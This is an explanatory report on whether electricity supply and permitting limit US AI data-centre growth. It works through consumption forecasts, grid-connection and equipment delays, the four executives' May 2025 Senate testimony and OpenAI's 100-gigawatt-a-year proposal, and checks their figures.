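# US AI and cloud executives on power and permitting as the bottleneck for AI

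## How a data centre gets its electricity, and where delays arise

Since 2025, the heads of several large US AI and cloud companies have argued that electricity, and the approvals needed to build and connect new supply, will limit how much AI the United States can run and could cause the country to lose its lead over China. Four executives made this argument to senators at a May 2025 hearing, whose official record is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Others say the limit is the supply of chips, the quality of algorithms, or the willingness of towns to accept data centres.

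An AI data centre is a warehouse of specialised chips that train AI models and answer users' requests. The campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts (GW) at peak, as much as 313,000 typical family homes, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026).

### Power, energy and capacity factor

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used, and energy is the total over time. A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), because a year has 8,760 hours. A power plant's nameplate capacity is its maximum output, and its capacity factor is its average output as a share of that maximum.

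Solar plants' average output is far below their nameplate capacity. The *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA), forecasts that solar will supply 8% of the power sector's roughly 4,390 TWh in 2026. That is an average of about 40 GW from panels with a nameplate capacity of about 168 GW (midway between the fleet's size at the start and end of the year), so the capacity factor is roughly a quarter. To generate as much energy over a year as a steady 1 GW of demand uses, a developer would need about 4 GW of solar panels, plus batteries or another plant to supply power at night. OpenAI later asked for 100 GW of new capacity a year, but the energy this would provide depends on the kind of plant built.

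There is a similar gap on the customer's side, because a developer requests a grid connection large enough to run every server and the cooling, plus a margin, and then rarely uses all of it. In the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centres use around half of their connection capacity on average, though they warn that the evidence for this figure is thin.

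A grid also has to meet its hour of highest demand, often on a very hot afternoon, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts that spare capacity at 76 GW if data centres could cut 0.25% of their yearly consumption by using less at peak times. He adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy. Gillett makes the related argument that the country has no shortage of energy but has trouble connecting new data centres and power plants to the grid.

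### How much electricity data centres use

In December 2024 Berkeley Lab estimated that data centres had used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, which it summarised as a doubling or tripling of their load. CoreWeave's chief executive quoted the percentages to the Senate. A June 2026 update by Smith and colleagues has since replaced that report. They put 2024 consumption at 192 TWh, or 4.7% of the national total. This is at the low end of the earlier estimates, partly because fewer AI chips had shipped than analysts first thought. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of the total, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

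The method multiplies the number of servers and chips that analysts expect manufacturers to ship by the power each one draws, then adds cooling and other overheads. The result depends heavily on small assumptions. For example, the forecast rises by a fifth if the machines that answer users' requests run at 30% of their capability in 2030 instead of 20% and draw more power while idle. The model also leaves out changes in whether the grid can supply the power. It forecasts how much electricity the equipment would use once plugged in, so it cannot show whether electricity supply will limit how much equipment is put to use.

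If data centres use 50% of their connection capacity on average, 649 TWh a year means 148 GW of capacity in 2030, or about 17 GW more every year from 2024. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, a range 60% higher than in the institute's previous scenarios. Ostrovsky extends the trend for AI alone and projects 100 GW of demand by the end of the decade.

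Estimates of data centres' share of US electricity demand growth differ more than they should. Smith and colleagues estimate 33% for 2024 to 2030. Marshall (2026), reporting on the same study in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, gives more than 40% over the next five years. The Deep Dive, reporting figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*, puts the share at about half for 2025 and expects it to stay there through 2030.

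Much of the disagreement is about how much other electricity demand will grow. Smith and colleagues take their national total from a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors grid reliability. That forecast implies that demand from everything except data centres will grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, in six years. The EIA's near-term figures are much lower, with total US generation rising by only 170 TWh between 2025 and 2027, or 85 TWh a year. Data centres on the Berkeley Lab path would add about 68 TWh a year up to 2028, which is most of that annual increase. So a third looks too low for data centres' share of demand growth over the next year or two, and a half is easier to believe.

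The Deep Dive's figure of 7% for data centres' current share of national electricity demand may be too high. It would require their use to have grown by about half in one year from Berkeley Lab's 2024 figure, whereas the IEA itself estimates worldwide growth of 17% in 2025. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports a comparison by the insurance broker Howden in which data centre demand grows 19% a year and the grid 2%. The contrast is real, but data centres account for only 4.7% of national demand, so 19% growth adds less than 1% to the total in a year. The strain comes from where demand grows and how quickly.

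### From an empty site to a running data centre

A company that wants a campus of about 1 GW starts by looking for land, ideally near a high-voltage line and a gas pipeline, and dealing with the county or city that controls zoning. If the land is already zoned for industry, this stage can take months. A contested rezoning can take a year or more, and the council may refuse it. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment as threats even to projects backed by big technology companies.

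The state environmental agency is involved mainly because of air pollution. Large data centres keep diesel engines for emergencies, and some run gas turbines all day. For a major new source of pollution, the Clean Air Act gives the agency one year to decide on a complete permit application.

Many data centres need no federal permit. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their own decisions, so a privately funded building on dry private land usually falls outside it. Filling a protected wetland does require a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps has 45 days to respond to a complete notice under one of its standing nationwide permits, and an individual permit takes much longer. Pipelines, long transmission lines and anything on federal land are more likely to need a full NEPA review. A 2023 amendment set deadlines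 of one year for shorter reviews and two years for longer ones, though agencies can extend them and lawsuits can follow.

Data centres are fairly quick to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permit filings, finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI assumes that about five months of that time falls between a finished roof and first operation, while crews install racks and networks. These figures count from the start of land clearing or construction, so they would exclude, for example, three years spent securing a grid connection beforehand.

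#### Connecting the data centre

Connecting to the grid, known as interconnection, is separate from permitting. The customer applies to the local utility and, in some regions, also to the operator of the wider grid. Engineers model the grid with the new load attached to find lines and transformers that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrades. The customer then signs a contract that settles who pays. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that the wait for utilities, transmission and connections lasts years. The wait varies a lot between utilities.

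Speculative requests make delays worse, because a developer can ask several utilities for power and then build in only one place. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), a company blog post and so a weaker source, reports that data centres had asked Oncor, the utility serving Dallas, for 293 GW by the end of September 2026. Oncor's record system-wide peak is 33.3 GW. Oncor put forward 45 GW for a new state process that sorts large customers before studying them. That figure is probably a better guide to what developers intend to build, but it still exceeds the record peak.

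#### Building new supply

If the region lacks spare generation, someone has to build a plant, and the plant joins a different queue. The 2,061 GW in the blog post's title is the capacity of power plants and batteries waiting to connect, and includes no data centres. The American Public Power Association, reporting Berkeley Lab's July 2026 count, puts the median time from a plant's request to a signed connection agreement at well over three years, and to operation at more than five. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, they had brought only 13% into service by the end of 2025 and withdrawn 75%.

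Power plants still wait years to connect to the grid, though the wait has begun to shorten. According to Gillett, the median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months (about 4.6 years) in 2023. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. Waits also vary widely by region. *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, by the energy data company Enverus, gives an average of 2.9 years in Texas and over seven in California and New York for projects that reached construction in 2025.

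New transmission is generally slower still. State regulators usually decide the route, and a line that crosses several states or federal land needs more than one decision. According to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, an AI data centre can be running in one year, but new energy infrastructure for it could take a decade. That is an upper estimate, but it explains why developers try so hard to avoid needing a new line.

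Developers can avoid grid connection delays by using behind-the-meter power, meaning generation on the user's side of the grid connection. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a study by the research firm Cleanview in which a third of planned data centres use this approach, mostly with gas. It can be fast. Ostrovsky gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

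It is less clear whether this works at ten times the size. The IEA calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a site relying on its own gas plant must build generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. With turbines already scarce, the agency doubts that on-site power is always quicker at scale. Satellite images showed clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US projects the agency tracked.

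#### Equipment, workers and chips

Any power supplier needs transformers, and a gas plant also needs turbines. Manufacturers allocate both through their order books, and a large unit ordered today commonly takes years to arrive. Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Electricians and pipefitters are also in short supply, and an electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years. The essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests that labour may turn out to be the most acute shortage, because nobody can mass-produce trained workers.

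Chip supply can also cause delays. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a large purchase of AI chips takes about half a year, a data centre one to two years, and a very large data centre with a power plant two to three. That half year is realistic only if the factories have chips to sell, and a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes around two years. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027.

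### What "permitting" leaves out

In speeches and testimony, "permitting" often refers to all of these delays, but government approval, the interconnection queue and the wait for equipment need different remedies. A legislature can set a deadline for an approval or abolish the requirement. A shorter environmental review does not speed up an interconnection study, which involves engineering work and negotiation over costs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets most of the rules for plants joining the interstate grid, while utilities and states have traditionally handled the data centre's own connection. The wait for a turbine depends on how soon a factory can make it, regardless of permits.

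The delays also interact. A developer may hesitate to put down a deposit on a turbine before it has a permit, or may get a plant approved and then find that it cannot afford the grid upgrades listed in the connection study. According to Berkeley Lab, more than 40% of power projects withdraw even after signing a connection agreement.

Many of these steps can run at the same time. The input whose shortage determines when a site can open is called the binding constraint, and more of any other input would not help. If a site's chips take six months, its building two years and its grid connection four years, finishing the building early does not change the opening date. At another site that already has a grid connection, the binding constraint may be chips.

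For the country as a whole, the main constraint on AI can change from year to year. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) describes a model by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov in which US AI systems produce around 125 tokens (the word fragments that language models generate) per person per day, while the available energy would allow about 44,500. In that model, chips were by far the main constraint at 2024 levels, and power could become the main constraint by 2028. However, a national average cannot show whether a given site can get connected. Smith and colleagues also describe a shortage of dies, the pieces of silicon from which manufacturers assemble AI chips, and the IEA sees simultaneous bottlenecks in chips, grid connections, turbines and capital.

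The main reason to expect the power shortage to ease is that AI companies can afford to pay much more for electricity. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts generation at about 7% of a data centre's cost, so paying double for the power plant would add only about 7% to the total. Paying double for 100 GW of gas generation would add $100 billion, equal to 20 years of the turbine makers' current capital spending, which ought to persuade them to expand. Ostrovsky likewise thinks supply will probably follow demand, since anyone who can afford the chips can afford the electricity. The argument is strongest for turbines and other manufactured equipment. It is weaker for grid studies and county votes, because offering more money does not speed them up.

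## What four executives told the Senate in May 2025

The hearing on 8 May 2025 lasted just over three hours, and electricity was one topic among many. The Senate Commerce Committee's chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, wanted to know how the United States could stay ahead of China in AI. Senators also asked about chip exports, state AI laws, copyright and deepfakes. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. According to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025), the companies wanted minimal regulation and maximum government support. Their energy requests fit that description, since they asked for faster permits and for federal help with the grid and worker training.

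Each witness filed a prepared statement, answered questions aloud, and later answered further questions in writing. They made their boldest claims about energy when speaking, and often put them more mildly in writing.

### Altman on the cost of intelligence

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked him how federal policy could encourage AI development in the United States. Altman replied that chips and network equipment would become cheaper as robots eventually made them, but "an electron is an electron". He said the cost of AI would therefore converge on the cost of energy, and the supply of energy would limit how much AI there could be. He could think of no long-term investment more important for the country than energy, though he said chips and other infrastructure mattered too.

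The reasoning is that the cost of a unit of AI work has two parts, the hardware and buildings it wears out and the electricity it uses. If automation pushes the first part towards zero and leaves the second unchanged, electricity becomes nearly the whole cost.

Today's costs are far from that. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $10 billion a year. A year's electricity for a constant gigawatt costs $0.7 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly what US industry pays. Electricity is then 6% to 7% of the total. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gave a similar figure, 7%, for generation's share of a data centre's cost. The estimate is rough, because buildings last longer than five years and real sites draw less than their full power. Still, hardware and buildings would have to become about 14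 times cheaper before electricity made up half the cost.

Convergence also requires hardware costs to fall faster than the cost of the electricity each task uses, but that electricity cost is falling too. In his prepared statement, Altman said the price of a given AI capability falls about tenfold a year. Cheaper electricity cannot explain a drop that fast, but better software and chips can, and they usually also reduce the energy each task uses. Altman also hoped that advanced nuclear fission and fusion would make energy cheaper, which would delay convergence further.

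Power can be a bottleneck even when it is a small share of the cost, because chips cannot run without a grid connection. But that argument is about waiting times in the next few years, and Altman's prediction about long-run costs does not support it. He made the short-run argument separately, to Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican. He listed quick permits for power alongside projects like Stargate and domestic chip manufacturing, and said that nothing else would help if the country got these wrong.

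He barely mentions energy in his prepared statement. He lists it with chips, training data and supercomputers as things that growing demand requires, and he does not discuss permits. He does give a reason to expect demand for power to rise. A model's intelligence, he writes, is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up takes several times more computing than the last.

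Altman also gave two different lists of what AI depends on. He told Cruz that the three key inputs were compute, algorithms and data, with compute covering "all the infrastructure we are talking about". In a later written answer about fusion research, he listed energy separately and left out algorithms, saying that American leadership depended on "energy, data, and chips".

### Intrator on power at scale

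Michael Intrator runs CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI. The company was using about 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, up from about 70 a year earlier, and by the hearing it had contracts for a total of 1.3 gigawatts. That was only slightly more than the planned peak demand of the Abilene campus alone.

Intrator distinguished between access to power and access to power at scale. A company can keep growing for a while by finding slack in existing grids. As data centres use up that slack and customers ask for sites nearer the size of Abilene, new supply has to come online. He expected that to be very hard under current regulation. This was the most careful version of the bottleneck argument at the hearing, because it explains how a company could multiply its power use by five in a year and still expect a shortage.

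Intrator was less precise about permitting. When Cruz asked who was winning the AI race, Intrator said America was ahead in physical infrastructure but called the ability to build very large projects the country's "Achilles heel". Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, then asked how permitting had affected his company and urged him to be as specific as he could. He called the subject "excruciating" but named no project, permit or length of delay, and offered to go into detail with her directly.

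In his more substantive prepared statement, he described approvals for data centres and energy projects as "often a critical bottleneck" and blamed sequential reviews, lawsuits, and timelines that vary from place to place. He asked for shorter waits for feasibility studies, interconnection and permits, but accepted that the federal government could not fix all of this alone. He wrote that failure would risk losing ground to China.

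Yet CoreWeave expected no construction delays of its own. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked in written questions on tariffs whether it expected any, and Intrator answered "No". He then listed difficulties the company plans for: long waits for switchgear and large transformers, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, and governments with too few staff to process zoning and permits.

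Both statements could be sincere. CoreWeave often moves into buildings that other companies provide, so those companies handle part of the permitting. It had also listed its shares six weeks before the hearing, and a newly public company has good reason to reassure investors. Even so, CoreWeave's statements are weak evidence that permits are holding it back, because the company plans around delays and expects to finish on time.

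### Brad Smith on wetlands and electricians

Microsoft's vice chair and president, Brad Smith, was the only witness to name a specific permit as the problem and say how long it took. He told Senator Ted Budd that the biggest permitting challenge in the United States was the federal wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. It often took 18 to 24 months, while Microsoft typically got its local and state permits in six to nine. "If we could just solve that", he said, the company could speed up a lot of work.

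Microsoft had more direct experience with permitting than the others. Smith said it had 872 permit applications open in more than 40 countries at last count. OpenAI, by contrast, told Senator Edward Markey in writing that partners such as Oracle and Microsoft had so far been responsible for assessing its sites.

The claim is still hard to generalise. The 872 applications cover every kind of permit worldwide, and Smith did not say how many US sites needed a wetlands permit. He also did not say whether his figure of 18 to 24 months included the Corps' quicker nationwide permits, though it sounds like the slower individual kind. If all the reviews start together, the wetlands permit would add nine to 18 months at a site that needs one. It would mainly delay building the data centre, not connecting it to the grid.

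In his prepared statement, Smith asked for predictable deadlines, standard procedures across agencies, one lead agency for each project, and more use of AI by the officials who review applications. He also asked for federal support to expand and modernise the grid. The statement does not mention wetlands. Marshall (2025), in *Big tech warns electricity, NEPA bottlenecks threaten AI build-out*, reported that the witnesses called permitting and labour shortages a major barrier. None of the four named NEPA, despite the headline.

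In writing, Smith called a national shortage of workers, including electricians and pipefitters, "perhaps the single biggest challenge" for data centre expansion. He estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over ten years. When Cruz asked about the race with China, Smith said the main factor would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78% of people live outside both countries. Wetlands permits can still be the slowest approval, but on Smith's ranking, faster permits would leave the biggest obstacle to building in place, and the race would still depend mainly on adoption abroad.

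He also told the Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno that the industry would account for only 15% of the additional electricity the country will need. He gave no source and no period. The figure is hard to square with the older Berkeley Lab forecast that Intrator cited (4.4% of US electricity in 2023, 6.7% to 12% in 2028). If total demand grows by a fraction *g* over those five years, then at the low end data centres' share of the growth is:

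(0.067 × (1 + *g*) − 0.044) ÷ *g*

This equals 15% only if *g* is about 0.28, so national demand would have to grow 28% in five years, or 5% a year. The EIA's near-term forecast is about 2% a year. At the high end, national demand would have to more than triple. Smith may have meant a longer period or a narrower definition of the industry, but 15% is almost certainly too low for US data centres this decade. Berkeley Lab's 2026 update puts the share at 33%.

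### Su on chips and efficiency

Lisa Su heads AMD, which designs processors and competes with Nvidia in AI chips. Her prepared statement sets out five priorities: moving faster, open technical standards, domestic chip manufacturing, talent, and export rules that let allies buy American technology. The first includes building data centres quickly and running them on "reliable, affordable, and clean energy sources". She kept the five priorities in her spoken opening but left out the line about energy.

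Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, was the only one of the four to raise demand from chip factories. Senator Bernie Moreno asked whether they use a lot of energy, and she said they do, so bringing manufacturing back to the US would need more power on top of what data centres need.

Su had more to say about energy efficiency. She told Nevada Democrat Jacky Rosen that chips had become 30 times more efficient over the last few years, but didn't specify which chips or years. In a written answer to Pennsylvania Democrat John Fetterman, she said that roughly half the power of a typical large AI system feeds the high-bandwidth memory attached to its processors, and the rest goes to other chips, networking, cooling and overheads. Moving data over longer distances takes far more energy, so AMD puts more memory close to the processor.

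This kind of efficiency allows more computing with a limited supply of power, but it may not reduce the total power used. Intrator told the committee that his company works to get as much computing as possible out of each data centre's fixed supply. A chip customer like his company would use a more efficient chip to do more work with the same megawatts.

### Wind, solar and coal

Moreno complained that wind and solar had made up 90% of new US power generation the year before, and called them unaffordable, scarce and unreliable. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that wind, solar and batteries had made up 94% of new capacity, and urged the executives to oppose President Trump's plans to end their incentives. Both figures measure nameplate capacity, so they overstate how much of the new energy came from wind and solar, but they also show what developers were able to build.

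The executives avoided taking sides. Su told Moreno that solar and wind did not power chip factories today but that there were opportunities for them to. Smith said the country needed a diversity of energy sources. Markey moved on without waiting for an answer about the incentives.

Altman gave two senators different answers about energy sources. He told the Utah Republican John Curtis that making energy cheaper in the short term probably meant more natural gas, with solar useful in some applications. In writing, he told the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz that OpenAI expected its near-term projects to include significant amounts of nuclear, solar, wind and battery storage, but he did not mention gas.

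In written questions, Schatz also asked Altman, Intrator and Smith, but not Su, whether they supported Trump's efforts to expand coal power for AI data centres. Altman left the choice of energy sources to policymakers and the energy industry. Intrator favoured a mix of renewables, nuclear and the cleanest fossil technologies, but did not say whether he supported coal. Smith said Microsoft saw no business case for using more coal to run its data centres, but that "other options" might sometimes be necessary in the near term.

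### Who pays for the power

Curtis asked how to protect households from higher electricity bills. Altman answered "much more supply". He said that if the government made it easy to build power plants at a reasonable profit, the market would build them and prices might even fall. This argument is sound but incomplete, because developers can build data centres faster than they can connect power plants, and in the meantime more customers compete for the same electricity.

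Smith answered that Microsoft pays its own way. He said that in southeastern Wisconsin the company had gone from using almost no electricity to being the state's largest industrial user, at about 400 megawatts. It had invested to help the utility expand generation, then asked the state regulator to raise Microsoft's rates so that neighbours would not have to pay for grid improvements.

Microsoft had agreed to buy the output of a reactor that Constellation owns and plans to restart at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Fetterman cited a report that data centres could raise household bills by as much as 20%, and asked Smith to commit that the deal would not raise electricity costs for families in the state. Smith said Microsoft's principles are to add as much electricity to the grid as it will use and to make sure its activity does not raise the local price.

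Fetterman then asked Smith to repeat the commitment in writing. Smith replied that the deal would add 835 megawatts to the regional grid and that Microsoft would bear the full cost of the plant's energy and capacity, but he did not repeat that prices would stay the same. Paying those costs does not guarantee stable prices, because a company can pay for all the wires and electricity it uses and still push up the market price for everyone else. The reactor should offset some of that pressure, but Microsoft did not expect it to start until 2028.

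Intrator made a more limited offer, saying that CoreWeave would pay an electricity rate with surcharges to protect other customers for at least one large expansion planned for later in 2025.

### Energy as an American advantage

Sullivan suggested that energy was one of America's advantages over China, and invited the companies to build in Alaska, where he promised a hundred years' supply of natural gas and plenty of cold weather. Smith agreed that the country had huge resources but warned him not to underestimate China's ability to build power plants, "maybe more and faster than any other country". He thought America's greatest advantage was its record of attracting talented people and giving them access to venture capital. That autumn, OpenAI made the comparison with China's power construction central to its campaign.

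### The companies' interests

All four companies would gain from what they asked for. Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion that fiscal year on AI infrastructure, over half of it in the United States, and faster approvals would let it put that money to use sooner. AMD sells chips for data centres. The companies were also one another's customers and suppliers. OpenAI had a contract worth nearly $12 billion with CoreWeave, and AMD worked closely with both OpenAI and Microsoft. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts would be.

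Altman and Microsoft also had an interest in new sources of energy. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from the first power plant planned by Helion, a company trying to generate power from fusion. Altman mentioned in his opening remarks that he had worked on Helion, but did not tell the senators what role or stake he had in it. In a later written answer he said government support for fusion research and pilot projects could be crucial. Senators had reason to ask about his connection to Helion when weighing his view that energy was the country's most important long-term investment, though the connection doesn't make that view wrong.

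### Agreement and differences

When Moreno asked the witnesses to confirm that the country needed dramatically more power generation, none of them objected. PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing* reported that all four urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects and fundraising. They also agreed that the United States was ahead of China but could lose its lead, and that one light set of federal rules would be better than fifty sets of state rules.

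The four executives differed on how much electricity mattered compared with everything else. Altman thought it would eventually determine the cost of AI. Intrator worried about getting enough of it in one place. Smith put workers and foreign customers first, and Su treated power as one part of one of her five priorities. None mentioned power when Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked each early in the hearing to say in five words or less what they needed from government. Smith asked for more electricians and broader AI education, Intrator for an easier way "to build large things", Su for policies to help the industry run faster, and Altman for a supply chain and sensible policy.

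## OpenAI's call for 100 gigawatts a year

Four months after the hearing, OpenAI began to argue for more power mainly by comparing the United States with China. In *Electrons Are Destiny*, a policy paper from September 2025, the company wrote that China had added 429 GW of electricity capacity in 2024, equal to a third of all US capacity. It called the difference between the two countries the "electron gap", but did not yet propose a figure for closing it.

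On 27 October 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, recommended a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year in a letter to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office. That was about twice what the country was building.

Lehane wrote that 100 GW a year would cover ordinary demand, replace retiring plants and give AI companies the power they need, while making energy cheaper for communities across the country. He did not say how much capacity each purpose would need, how OpenAI had arrived at the total, or what kinds of plants should be built.

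### What OpenAI asked for

Many of Lehane's requests concern factories. He wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip plants to their suppliers, to makers of transformers and the special steel inside them, and to AI servers and data centres. Extending it to servers and data centres would benefit OpenAI directly. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, and for a federal reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and raw semiconductor materials, modelled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

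In September, OpenAI had asked the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to give AI projects priority for turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment. That would have moved AI companies ahead of other buyers without increasing the supply. Lehane instead proposed using the law to finance new production, which could increase it.

He asked for federal loans for transmission lines, rules for sharing the cost of lines between regions, and more authority for FERC to approve lines that states block. He also wanted automatic enforcement of FERC's deadlines for connecting power plants, and a fast track for simple projects such as batteries.

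He also asked for faster connection of curtailable loads, meaning large users that agree to cut their draw when supply is tight. His model was Texas, where projects can connect before the grid operator has finished all the upgrades. Of his requests, this one could probably help soonest, because it doesn't depend on a new power plant. The IEA estimates in *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* that flexible connections could let 750 to 900 GW of stalled projects join grids worldwide, though that total combines power plants, storage and large users.

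On permits, Lehane asked for faster water-quality certifications, broader nationwide permits for power lines and similar projects, and uniform air-pollution rules for backup generators. He supported the SPEED Act, a bipartisan bill to shorten NEPA reviews, and wanted agencies to exempt projects with little environmental effect. He did not single out the individual wetlands permit, which Brad Smith had called the country's biggest permitting problem.

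For training, OpenAI asked for federal money to help local "AI Hubs" connect companies with community colleges and trade schools. Lehane cited an analysis commissioned by OpenAI, which found that the company's building plans would need about 20% of the existing workforce in trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics over five years. If that is right, it is also a problem for the 100 GW target, because power plants need many of the same workers.

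The rest of the letter has little to do with electricity. Among other things, Lehane asked Congress to protect companies from state laws on the safety of advanced models if they cooperate with federal AI testing.

### What the capacity figures include

China's 429 GW was mostly solar. Climate Energy Finance's *Monthly China Energy Update December 2024* (2025) lists 277 GW of solar, 79 GW of wind, 54 GW of thermal plants (mostly coal), 14 GW of hydropower and 4 GW of nuclear. Nuclear made up less than 1% of what China added that year, although OpenAI had called the gap "most striking" in advanced technologies, since China had 33 reactors under construction and the United States had none.

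OpenAI gave no source for its US figure of 51 GW. The closest official number is the EIA's 48.6 GW, of which 30 GW was solar (Utility Dive, 2025) and 10.4 GW was batteries, according to the EIA's *U.S. battery storage capacity increased 66 per cent in 2024* (2025). Batteries store electricity but do not generate it, and China's total excludes them. The solar, wind, hydropower, nuclear and thermal capacities in Enerdata's *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024* add up to the national total without batteries.

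| Capacity added (GW) | China | US with batteries | US without batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 429 | 48.6 | 38 |
| 2025 | 543 | 53 | 38 |
| 2026 | about 270 by end of October | 86 planned | 62 planned |

Excluding batteries, China added 11 times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. OpenAI's figures imply about eight times, so the company understated its own case. The EIA's figures cover only utility-scale plants. Enerdata's *Global renewable capacities rose by 585 GW in 2024* reports an international count of over 38 GW of new US solar, about 8 GW more than the EIA's, probably because it includes rooftops. Adding those 8 GW lowers the ratio to about nine.

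The gap widened in 2025. China added 315 GW of solar, 119 GW of wind and about 93 GW of coal and gas, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, its most since 2002, but 15 GW of that was batteries, as the EIA reported in *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

China added less generating capacity in 2026 than in 2025. Its total capacity rose from 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), to 4,160 GW at the end of October, according to National Business Daily's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is an increase of about 270 GW. CEEP-BIT, an energy research centre in Beijing, puts the increase for the same ten months of 2025 at 398 GW. Nearly all of the drop was in solar. China added roughly 130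 GW of solar, half as much as a year earlier, while wind additions held steady at about 70 GW.

US developers planned a record 86 GW for 2026, but they usually build less than they plan. At the start of 2024 they planned 62.8 GW, according to the EIA's *Solar and battery storage to make up 81% of new U.S. electric-generating* (2024), but built 48.6 GW. In mid-2025 they still expected to add 64 GW that year, according to the EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from* (2025), but built 53 GW. If they fall short by similar proportions in 2026, they will add about 67 to 71 GW, over a quarter of it batteries.

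Lehane did not say whether batteries count towards the 100 GW. If they do, expected additions come close to the target. Lewis (2026), writing for the news site Electrek, reports that developers expected to add 82.7 GW of renewables and storage in the 12 months after July 2026, while fossil and nuclear capacity was due to shrink by 1.4 GW. If batteries don't count, the country still has to more than double its recent pace of adding capacity.

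### Where the 12% comes from

Lehane noted that China accounted for more than half of global electricity growth, then wrote that the United States "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%". A reader would take the 12% as the US share of world growth, which is how OpenAI had described it in September, with a footnote to the IEA.

The IEA summary cited in that footnote, *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*, gives no such figure for the United States. Its "more than half" also refers to growth in electricity demand, but OpenAI placed it beside figures for new power plants.

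The 12% is almost certainly the ratio of US to Chinese additions, since 51 ÷ 429 is 11.9%. OpenAI described the 51 GW as "roughly one-eighth of China's increase" in *Seizing the AI opportunity*, a post published the same day as the letter. The US share of world capacity growth was below 9%, since the world added 585 GW of renewables alone in 2024.

The figure doesn't fit well as a share of demand growth either. The IEA first estimated that US demand grew 2% in 2024, and its later *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* put the growth at 2.8%. At those rates, the United States accounted for roughly 7% to 10% of the world's increase. The mistake makes the United States look better than it was, so correcting it does not weaken OpenAI's argument.

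### How much electricity 100 GW would produce

The answer depends on the plants' capacity factor, which is about 25% for solar and about 90% for nuclear:

- 100 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.25 = 219 TWh a year
- 100 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 = 788 TWh a year

The second figure equals 18% of current US generation, and the plants built in one year would produce it. After five years at that rate, the new plants could produce almost as much electricity as the whole country does now.

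The IEA expects US electricity demand to grow by nearly 2% a year through 2030, or roughly 85 TWh a year, with data centres responsible for about half. On that forecast, adding 100 GW of solar a year would produce two and a half times the extra electricity needed, leaving plenty to replace retiring plants. But the forecast behind Berkeley Lab's 2026 report expects demand to grow by about 230 TWh a year. In that case, 100 GW of solar a year would fall slightly short, even if no retiring plants had to be replaced. Growth so far has been much closer to the IEA's forecast.

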